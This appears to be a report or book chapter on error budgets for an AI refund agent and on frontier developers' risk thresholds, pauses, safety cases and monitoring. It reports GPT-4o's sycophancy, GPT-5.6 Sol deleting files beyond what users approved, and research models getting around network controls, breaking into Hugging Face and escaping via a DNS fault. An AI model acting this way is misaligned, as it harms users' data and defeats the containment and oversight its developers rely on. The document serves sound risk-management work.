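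An error budget gives both sides an agreed limit on failures. Product managers set a target for the quarter, such as answering 99.999% of queries successfully, which leaves a budget of 0.001% for failures. A monitoring system counts the failures, so neither side has to measure its own results. A fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries fail uses up 20% of the budget. Developers may release new versions as long as some budget remains. When it runs out, releases stop temporarily and the team works on testing and resilience. Google also mentions gentler responses, such as slowing releases when the budget is nearly gone.

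The method gives developers a reason to care about failures, because the next one could delay their launch. Failures they didn't cause, such as a network outage, also count against the budget. Google notes that the method depends on reliability engineers having the authority to stop a launch.

Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a later chapter on service level objectives (the company's name for such targets), calls for a written policy that lists what to do when the budget runs out, who will do it, and how to settle disagreements. Google warns that without this commitment, a target is just another number in a report. Yet if the budget runs out and some of the people involved don't want to apply the policy, Google tells them to renegotiate it. That may be reasonable for a target on loading times, but the refund shop should renegotiate its limit only while the agent is meeting it.

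### The refund agent's budget

The 2% limit, which comes from the staff's record, allows the agent 2,000 wrong decisions in a month of 100,000 requests. The burn rate measures how fast the agent is using them up. Griffith and Furino (2025), in *Dashboards & Dragons*, a talk by two engineers at the financial data company Bloomberg, define it as the errors observed in a period divided by the error budget for that period. For the refund agent, that is its error rate divided by 2%:

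| Error rate | Wrong decisions a day | Burn rate | How long the budget lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 0.5 | Half is left after a month |
| 2% | 67 | 1 | 30 days |
| 3% | 100 | 1.5 | 20 days |
| 6% | 200 | 3 | 10 days |
| 20% | 667 | 10 | 3 days |

If a faulty update raises the error rate to 6%, the agent uses up the budget in ten days. If it kept running at that rate, it would make 6,000 wrong decisions in the month, and the 4,000 above the limit would cost the shop $200,000.

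Monitoring tools can count server errors as they happen, but people have to find wrong decisions. Suppose clerks grade 100 random decisions a day, at a cost of $500, and raise an alarm if six or more are wrong. An agent at the 2% limit would set off a false alarm about once every two months, but an agent with a 6% error rate would set off the alarm on only 56% of days. If the clerks instead add up a week's 700 decisions and raise an alarm at 25 errors, they will almost certainly catch the 6% rate, but by then the agent has used 70% of its error budget. The shop can use both alarms, much as Griffith and Furino compare burn rates over several periods to distinguish a brief problem from a lasting one.

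The budget also needs the right period. Suppose the agent gets 6% of decisions wrong in the last ten days of June and the first ten days of July, and makes no errors otherwise. It makes 2,000 errors in each month and meets both monthly limits, despite making 4,000 errors in 20 days. Google recommends a rolling window of four weeks, which would reveal the problem because one window would cover all 20 days. Every window would also contain the same number of weekends, because it lasts a whole number of weeks.

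Customers writing in a second language need their own error budget. In the earlier example, the agent's overall burn rate would be 0.95, but the rate for these customers would be 5, because they had 1,000 errors against a budget of 200. Google lets teams set separate targets for different kinds of request or customer.

### Why a leak needs its own rule

The shop's limit for data leaks is one a year, or about 0.08 a month. One leak uses up the whole year's budget, so a burn rate gives no useful warning. Stopping new releases, the usual response to an empty budget, would leave the leaking version in service. The shop needs to switch off record lookups after a single confirmed leak and keep them off until engineers have found and fixed the cause.

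This rule will sometimes seem excessive, because even an agent exactly at the limit will leak in most years, and the shop will have to use the rule when nothing has got worse. The cost is modest, though. If clerks took over every request for three days, they would handle 10,000 requests at $4 more each than the agent costs, adding $40,000 in total.

For wrong decisions too, the policy has to change which version is running as well as stop new ones. It might look like this:

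| What happens | What the shop does | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| The burn rate reaches 3 after a release | Returns to the previous version | The engineer on duty |
| The agent uses half its budget in ten days | Sends more doubtful requests to clerks | The head of customer support |
| The agent uses its whole budget | Allows only fixes, and runs a version that tests within the limit or has clerks decide | The product manager |
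| One customer sees another's data | Switches off record lookups | Any engineer or support supervisor |

Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. The engineer on duty at 3 a.m. can't wait for a meeting before stopping it. A needless stop costs the shop some clerks' wages, but a hasty restart could expose another customer's address. The shop can let many people switch off lookups but make one named manager responsible for switching them back on.

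### How teams count wrong answers

Much published practice still covers only uptime, speed and server errors. *Engineering Error Budgets*, from GitLab, which runs a platform for software developers, sets a target of 99.95%. This allows each product group about 20 minutes of failure in 28 days, and a group that exceeds it has to put reliability ahead of new features. GitLab counts requests that return a server error, background jobs that crash and responses that are too slow. It doesn't count a wrong answer that arrives promptly unless the group has defined its own measure.

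Griffith and Furino name the correctness of a language model's output as a key issue and mention judge models as a tool for watching agents, but they don't set a limit on wrong answers. One of their example limits requires 99.9% of requests to finish without a server error, and another requires 99.9% of responses to begin within half a second.

Google's chapter describes two ways to measure correctness in systems that process data. Engineers can feed in cases with known answers and count how often the output matches, or check a sample of real outputs with a slower, independent method. The refund team could run 50 old requests with known answers every morning, which would quickly reveal a badly broken update. It would still need clerks to grade a random sample of real decisions to calculate the burn rate, because the old requests may not resemble the new ones.

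Some engineers now build such checks into the release process. InfoQ's *Engineering on Shifting Ground*, a series from December 2026, presents three projects: finding drug side effects in text, drafting reports of suspicious financial activity, and reviewing the US form employers use to confirm that new staff are allowed to work. The projects use human review, tamper-evident records of decisions, and release gates, which are tests a new version must pass before anyone uses it. All three come from a certification course, so they show how a team might design these controls but not how many companies use them.

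In the financial reports project described in InfoQ's *Engineering Around Non-Determinism*, judge models grade the drafts and engineers rerun a set of reference cases after each change. The stated aim is "zero-hallucination compliance", meaning no invented facts at all. No release gate can establish that, because by the 3 ÷ *n* rule, even 300 reference cases with no invented facts would be consistent with a rate of 1%.

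A gate that tests only accuracy can also pass a system that delivers too few usable results. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* compared six kinds of check and found that voting among several answers and asking a model to correct itself did not recover lost accuracy, but only held back doubtful records. The article recommends tracking yield, the share of usable results that a system delivers, as well as accuracy. A new version of the refund agent could meet the 2% limit by passing half its requests to clerks, so the shop also needs a limit on hand-overs.

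### Evidence that error budgets work

The evidence that error budgets reduce failures is weak. Google and GitLab explain in detail how they use them, but neither compares services that have a budget with similar services that don't, or failure rates before and after a team adopted one. The case for error budgets rests on experience and a plausible mechanism. Google says changes are the leading cause of outages, so a team that pauses its changes should have fewer outages.

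That reasoning is weaker for an AI feature, which can get worse while the team changes nothing, because customers learn new tricks, the returns policy changes, or the supplier updates the model. Some engineers doubt the reasoning for ordinary software as well. The QCon San Francisco conference in November 2026 scheduled a talk about Netflix called "The Freeze Paradox: Why Stopping Deployments Doesn't Stop Failures".

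An error budget is still useful regardless of this evidence, because it makes people agree on a response before they know whose launch it will delay. The shop can check its own records to see whether the response lowers the error rate. If two pauses in releases haven't lowered it, the shop should use the next pause to find out what else is causing the errors.

### Releasing a new version in stages

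Canarying means giving a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose the shop sends 5% of requests to a new version of the agent for three days and has clerks grade all 500 of its decisions, at a cost of $2,500. The team agrees to withdraw the version if 18 or more are wrong.

A version with a 2% error rate has about a 1% chance of failing this test, while one with a 6% error rate has about a 99% chance. The 6% version would make about 30 wrong decisions in those three days, compared with 600 if the shop had released it to everybody. But a version with a 3% error rate would fail only about a quarter of the time. The shop could catch more versions like this by running the trial for longer or on a larger share of requests. Google lists the length of the trial and the share of requests as regular subjects of dispute between developers and reliability engineers.

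A staged release does little to catch rare failures. If the new version leaks a record once in 50,000 requests, there is only about a 10% chance of seeing a leak in a whole month at 5% of traffic. A staged release also can't show problems that develop slowly, such as customers sharing a phrase that gets them refunds they aren't owed.

To withdraw a new version quickly, the team has to keep the old one ready to run, along with its instructions and tool settings. If the shop rents its model, it should find out how long the supplier will keep the old version available. Restoring the old version doesn't undo what the faulty one has already done, so the shop also needs a list of the affected decisions in order to reopen them.

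### Testing again after an update

The model can change even when the shop releases nothing. *Randomness in large language models* (Vilhuber, 2026) lists silent updates by the supplier among the reasons the same request can produce different outputs. Turning off deliberate randomness does not prevent these updates. A model's name may not identify its version either. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI released a new GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026, while its coding tool, Codex, kept using the July version under the same name. The shop should record the exact version behind each decision and, where the supplier allows it, keep using that version until a new one has passed the shop's tests.

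The shop's own data can also drift away from what the agent was built to handle. Panellists in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) discussed shifts in meaning and in the numerical representations a system uses to find relevant documents. They recommended evaluating a system continuously after launch, because such failures give no warning.

One good way to test an update is to replay real requests. For the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. An automatic grader counted the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies would break the rules on harassment. To check the method, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, and the simulated rates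 typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. The forecast for disallowed sexual content rose from 50 to 70 in 100,000 replies, which OpenAI considered low enough to release the model.

The refund shop could replay 10,000 past requests with the payment system disconnected. Clerks would need to grade only the cases where the old and new versions disagree, because on the rest both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the versions disagree on 400 requests, and the new one is right on 150 and wrong on 250. It makes 100 more errors than the old version, so its error rate is one percentage point higher. Grading the 400 cases costs $2,000, compared with $50,000 for all 10,000. The method is less reliable when the new version asks a question that the old one didn't, because the records don't contain the customer's answer.

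Engineers can simulate whole conversations to look for dangerous cases that are missing from past records. In a health-care project presented at a conference by AI Engineer (2026), a team generated thousands of dialogues from hazards it had worked out with clinicians. A judge model marked each dialogue pass or fail, and the team compared the model's labels with those of ten clinicians from different specialties.

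Small differences between versions need caution when a judge model does the grading. Airbnb's *From weeks to a day* gives the example of two systems that score 0.812 and 0.819. Airbnb does not consider a difference worth acting on if it reverses with a different judge, even if it is statistically significant.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

Medical device makers can agree with a regulator on limits for future updates before making the updates. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before it significantly changes a device. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application, as long as it follows the agreed procedure. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December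 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

A plan has three parts, which the refund shop could copy:

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | New versions of the same model, and better retrieval of the returns policy |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and introduce each change, and the results a change must achieve | At most 12 errors in 1,000 new requests, a separate check for each language group, then three days at 5% of traffic |
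| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will control the risks | A new version may refuse more valid claims, so clerks review a sample of refusals |

Changes outside the plan need a new decision. For the shop, these would include letting the agent approve refunds above $500, answer in another language or access new kinds of customer data. Any of them could create a hazard that nobody has assessed, even if the error rate on ordinary requests stays the same.

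The plan removes the temptation to choose the pass mark after seeing the results. It also saves engineers the time they would spend arguing for every routine update. But it depends on the company controlling when its product changes, and a shop can't do that if its supplier updates the model without notice. The plan also covers only the failures that somebody thought to test for, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 shows how serious that limitation can be.

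### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before the launch:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
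| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests | Mostly about harm from malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| A launch test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none |

OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was an especially poor guide, because people often like a model that agrees with them. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably made the model more agreeable. The refund shop would make the same mistake if it judged its agent by customer ratings, since an agent that approved every request would get excellent ratings.

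Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that combining the changes may have caused the problem, so a team has to test the version it will release.

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly once it recognised the problem. It monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it could see the behaviour was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days meant a very large number of conversations.

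Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when user trials look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. These commitments don't specify how strong a tester's doubts must be to block a launch. The refund shop could settle this in advance by letting any experienced clerk who has tried a new version delay its release for two days while the team looks into the objection.

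### File deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had measured a related problem in GPT-5.6 Sol before the launch. The system card of July 9, 2026, reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, though the absolute rates were low. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a case from the card in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines (simulated computers). The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and deleted workspaces on them that may have contained unsaved work.

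Users then reported similar losses. By July 17, OpenAI had confirmed that the model had deleted users' files without permission, calling the deletions rare, honest mistakes, according to *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (Jucan, 2026), which cites The Register. One user who complained, Matt Shumer, acknowledged that he had given the agent full access to his computer.

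OpenAI had a test for a closely related failure. It measures whether a model can finish a task without overwriting the user's changes and data. OpenAI had given earlier models cautious instructions to prevent overwriting, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without them so that the model could work more independently. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites alone. The two were equal on a combined score that also required the model to complete the task, so a team that looked only at that score would have missed the decline.

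The card recommended that people supervise the model during longer coding jobs. A warning to users is the weakest kind of safeguard. A team that compares each version with the one it replaces could have required stronger safeguards when it saw the agent exceeding its instructions more often, such as asking the user to confirm any deletion or keeping deleted files for 30 days. Either measure would have protected users however often the agent exceeded its instructions.

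### How limits slip

A company can also abandon its limit gradually, without anyone deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. When engineers found damage after early flights, they analysed it, concluded that enough of the ring had survived, and accepted damage of that kind. Each safe return made the next case look more normal. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that the cold could stop the rings from sealing, but managers overruled them.

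Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules. They reviewed the damage and recorded their reasons every time, so paperwork alone would not have prevented the disaster. But they compared each new case with the last one they had accepted, so the original requirement no longer affected their decisions.

The refund agent's limit could slip the same way. Suppose the agent ends June with an error rate of 2.3%, above its 2% limit. The shop is busy, nobody complains, and the managers let the next release go ahead. In July the rate is 2.6%, which seems close to what they accepted in June. If each accepted rate is 15% higher than the one before, each step looks small, but the limit doubles to 4% after five such decisions.

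Google suggests a common rule for error budgets: if a service misses its target but customers are satisfied, loosen the target. That makes sense for delays that customers notice but don't mind. But a customer who is wrongly refused may think the refusal was correct and be satisfied, so a lack of complaints is a poor reason to accept more wrong decisions.

GitLab allows temporary exceptions, including for teams that have planned repairs but don't yet have the money for them. One group has a target of 99.79%, which allows it about 85 minutes of failure every 28 days instead of 20 minutes. To limit the risk, GitLab publishes the reason and a review date for each exception and requires approval from both a product director and a senior infrastructure manager.

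The refund shop could also restore the 2% limit automatically when an exception expires, and require anyone requesting another exception to state the total increase since the shop first set the limit. Someone asking to go from 3.5% to 4% would then have to state that the new limit would be double the original 2%.

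## How do AI developers set limits for catastrophic risks?

The refund shop can count its agent's wrong decisions, repay the customers and correct the agent. The developers of the most capable AI models also have to limit harms that nobody could repair, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon or shut down a country's power grid. No model has yet caused a catastrophe on that scale, so developers have no such failures to count.

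Waiting for catastrophes to happen so that developers can measure their rate would defeat the purpose of setting a limit. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, it would need about 300 years without one to show that it meets this limit, but developers replace their best models within months. An error budget doesn't help either, because the first catastrophe would use up all of it.

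Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that other dangerous industries improved by learning from accidents. With AI, the first serious accident could be irreversible, and dangerous abilities may appear before anyone has built safeguards against them. A model might also hide an ability during a test, so a test that finds no dangerous ability is doubtful evidence that the model has none.

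### Capability thresholds

Developers therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger required safeguards whether or not the model has harmed anyone. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a related commitment, shared by many developers, to halt development if a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards for it are ready.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

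In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Before reaching that conclusion, OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might be at this level and then required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

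### From a risk tolerance to paired thresholds

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, ask developers to start with the harm rather than the model by first stating their risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per year. Where severity is hard to measure, a developer can set a limit for a specific scenario, such as "no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure".

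The developer then turns the tolerance into things it can measure. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as how hard the model is to steal or how many times a month users get past its filters. Each danger threshold has a matching safeguard threshold, so a model that reaches a certain score may exist only if its safeguards are strong enough.

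Campos and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional rule about Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises. If a model scores 60%, the developer must maintain security level 3, on a scale of how well it protects the model from theft, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. (The paper's wording has damage "below $500M", but the limit makes sense only for damage above that.)

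The paper doesn't give a calculation for this rule. A simple one might assume that criminals can do the damage only by stealing the model. The yearly risk is then the chance of a theft multiplied by the chance that the thieves succeed in causing the damage. With invented estimates from experts, a 1% tolerance would give these pairs:

| Score on hacking tasks | Chance that thieves would cause the damage | Highest acceptable chance of theft per year |
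|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 50% |
| 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 50% | 2% |

A developer whose security keeps the chance of theft at 5% a year may hold a model that scores 60% but not one that scores 80%. Under the scheme, it would have to stop development until its security was good enough. It could not accept more risk instead, because any two of the three quantities (tolerance, ability and safeguards) determine the third. Campos and colleagues add that developers have few effective safeguards against the worst harms, so in practice they can adjust only how capable a model they build.

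The middle column is the hardest to fill in. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts in several rounds. The experts might identify the tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. The developer would learn more about risk from a test built from those tasks than from a general benchmark. The paper recommends doing most of this work before the final training run, when there is still time to build safeguards and less commercial pressure to release.

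Harm could come from paying customers misusing the model as well as from theft, so the developer has to divide its tolerance among these routes, as the refund shop did with its leaks. Campos and colleagues call this a risk budget. They also define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, so one developer can't claim all of it. If ten developers each ran an independent 1% annual risk of the same catastrophe, the chance of at least one occurring in a given year would be almost 10%.

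### What developers have committed to

Stelling and colleagues checked how closely 12 companies' published safety frameworks matched this approach. They graded each framework on 65 weighted criteria, covering how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who is responsible for decisions. They recorded quotations and their reasoning for each grade. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

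A company that combined the best practices from all the frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median. At least one company had already committed to each of these practices, so the youth of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores.

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. In 2025, for example, Meta's framework committed it to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if Meta could not reduce the risk. Google DeepMind's thresholds referred to a heightened risk of severe harm. xAI published a clear numerical limit, under which it would deploy a model only if the model lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. However, a MASK score does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

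Many frameworks also allowed companies to avoid acting. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major steps, including pauses in development, and the frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final decision. Some companies weakened their commitments in revised frameworks without clearly explaining why. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

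These grades measure written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice, and they focus more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. All the evaluators worked at SaferAI when they did the study, as did nearly everyone who wrote the scheme they used as the benchmark, so a company that deliberately chose a different approach would lose marks for it. But vague wording is a problem under any approach, because outsiders can't check whether a company has kept its risk "acceptable" if it never defines the word.

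OpenAI has changed its documents since the December 2025 evaluation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for managing the most serious risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), by August OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023.

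### Do thresholds limit the risk?

The main objection to capability thresholds is that capability is only one part of risk. Suppose two developers have equally capable hacking models. One lets 500 vetted security firms use its model under supervision, and the other lets anyone download its model. Both models cross the threshold, but the second is far more likely to help a criminal. The threshold includes neither a probability nor an amount of harm, so it can't measure this difference in risk.

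Another gap is that a model can evidently do real damage before its developer puts it in the most dangerous class. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). At the time, OpenAI had not classed any model as Critical, its most dangerous class.

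Thresholds that compare a model with existing tools can loosen gradually, as the refund agent's limit could. If each new model raises a criminal's chance of success by 10% over the tools already available, five releases raise it by 61%. Stelling and colleagues similarly criticize companies that measure their risk against competitors' models, because the whole industry could lower its standards together. A developer can prevent this drift by comparing every model with the tools available in one fixed year.

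Supporters of thresholds can reply that nobody has credible probabilities to use instead. In the theft example, experts might put the chance that thieves would cause the damage anywhere from 1% to 30%. At 1%, the developer could meet its 1% tolerance with no security at all, while at 30% it would have to keep the chance of theft to about 3% a year. A company under pressure to release a model could choose the estimate that suits it and present the result as science. With a threshold, it can at least test whether the model completes a hacking task.

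Campos and colleagues accept much of this, conceding that the link between abilities and risks is still difficult to quantify with current methods. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a lack of stable scientific consensus across the field. They note that what a model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the systems around it, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A probability calculated from an incomplete list would be too low.

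Ziosi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of problem: those that lack a scientific answer, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on the answer but don't carry it out. In the dispute over thresholds, estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe is a problem of the first kind, which justifies using a model's abilities as a stand-in for now. But a company can decide how much risk it would accept without knowing how much it is running, so the lack of good estimates doesn't explain why so few frameworks include a clear tolerance.

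A limit can also be a rule instead of a probability. Ziosi and colleagues mention the safety goal "no single failure shall cause loss of life", which resembles the aviation rule against relying on one part. In August 2026, OpenAI applied a similar principle to its research computers by designing its controls so that breaking into one program or service would not be enough to reach the internet without permission. Engineers can check a system against such a rule by looking for a single fault that would cause the harm.

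### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. In August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Axios reported that Anthropic says its own safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Without a common standard for when to stop, outsiders can't tell which company made the better decision.

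Another pause followed an escape on September 20. 日本時事新聞 reports that an agent training on a search task exploited a fault in the settings for DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause the activity behind its most serious alerts if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

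OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers, which suggests that a single fault had let the agent out.

On September 28, during this pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

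Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that a safety case for AI can use: the model can't cause the harm, safeguards would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to try. OpenAI can no longer use the first argument for cyberattacks by Astra. According to 日本時事新聞, the company also says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it can't depend on the third. The case for training such a model therefore depends mostly on containment and monitoring, and the September escape showed that both still had weaknesses.

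OpenAI's proposed procedure is stricter than a threshold alone. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If somebody finds a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must immediately begin its plan for pausing every affected run.

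OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, extends the reviews to a model's whole life. A model has to pass a safety review before each move to a new stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. 日本時事新聞 summarises the stages:

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems without internet access | Containment and monitoring |
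| Internal deployment | Staff, for real work with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation of suspicious use |

OpenAI treats internal deployment as a large change in risk, because the model can then affect the company's own systems. Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of past coding work.

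During research, OpenAI's central control system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Jobs also stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop would probably have saved more time in September, because the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. Campos and colleagues would call the 35 seconds a control indicator. Whether it is fast enough depends on how much damage a model could do in that time and how much damage OpenAI would accept.

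The conditions for restarting are less clear than those for stopping. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a forum post about an earlier suspension, describes an AI-assisted literature search that found no numbers and no solid account of the conditions a developer must meet before resuming. Sources usually said that risk must fall to "an acceptable level", which the post calls circular. In the post's view, the closest to an answer is Alaga and Schuett's proposal to set a higher standard for resuming than for stopping, though they don't define what counts as adequate for each ability. After the September escape, OpenAI made specific repairs before it resumed, which is better than a general assurance. But a developer that sets the standard only after a failure can choose one that its finished repairs already meet.

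The procedure also depends on people being willing to object. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its oversight bodies. Wang had co-led the safety case programme. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The letter gives only their side, but if their description is accurate, dissenting reports will be less useful because their writers may hold back.

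Outside scrutiny could reduce that dependence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including METR, would begin evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Assessors invited by a developer have less power than a nuclear regulator, which can shut down a plant.

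### What a team can infer from a developer's limits

If a developer follows its framework, it has tested its model for certain dangerous abilities and added safeguards where it found them. These thresholds and safeguards can also cause problems for a team that builds on the model. Filters against cyberattacks may block legitimate requests from a security company. A pause or a failed review may delay the next model, so a product plan that depends on a particular release date needs an alternative.

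Even if a developer shows that its model won't help anybody make a weapon, the team can't infer that its own product will rarely fail. The developer's result doesn't measure how often a refund agent misreads the returns policy. The scale of harm is different too. If the agent sent out thousands of customers' records and this cost the shop $5 million, the shop might close, but the loss would be only 1% of the $500 million in the Cybench example. A developer could leave such an event out of its catastrophic risks, while the shop has to treat it as intolerable.

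The developer's tests also don't cover the team's own tools. The shop gives its agent access to customer records and a payment system. The developer probably didn't test the model with either, so the shop still has to do its own hazard analysis.

A high cyber rating is still a reason for the shop to recheck its safeguards. The shop graded the agent's worst case by the permissions it had given, such as opening one customer's record at a time. If the agent can also run code, a model that is good at finding security flaws may reach systems that the shop never meant to open. In July, OpenAI's research models used an internal service for distributing software packages to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated, and to reach the internet. The shop can reduce this risk by removing the agent's ability to run code and by keeping the lookup tool on a server that the agent can't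 change. If the shop doesn't need the model's hacking abilities, it could also choose a less capable model that still meets the 2% limit on wrong decisions.

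## Who decides how much risk other people bear?

The refund shop alone has chosen all of its agent's limits, although other people bear part of the harm. Suppose that raising the limit for wrong decisions from 2% to 3% would let the shop send 12,000 fewer requests a month to clerks, saving $60,000. The 1,000 extra errors would cost the shop $50,000 and its customers $30,000. The shop would gain $10,000 a month, even though it and its customers together would lose $20,000.

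Some of the people at risk aren't customers. If a man orders a lamp for a friend, her address is in the shop's records, and the agent could reveal it to a stranger. She gets none of the savings and can't avoid the risk by shopping elsewhere. In *The Threshold Problem*, a short essay on AI safety thresholds, Freese (2026) argues that a risk has a distribution as well as a probability, since some people get the benefit while others suffer the damage, and that the person doing the calculation may have billions invested in going ahead. Freese concludes that deciding what risk other people must live with is a political judgement. Calculating that the shop gains $10,000 and its customers lose $30,000 doesn't settle whether the shop may make that trade for them.

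### Who should accept the risk inside a company

At Google, the product team usually decides how reliable a service needs to be, and the aim is to match the service's risk to what "the business is willing to bear". If a service has no product team, the engineers building it often make the decision, sometimes without realising it.

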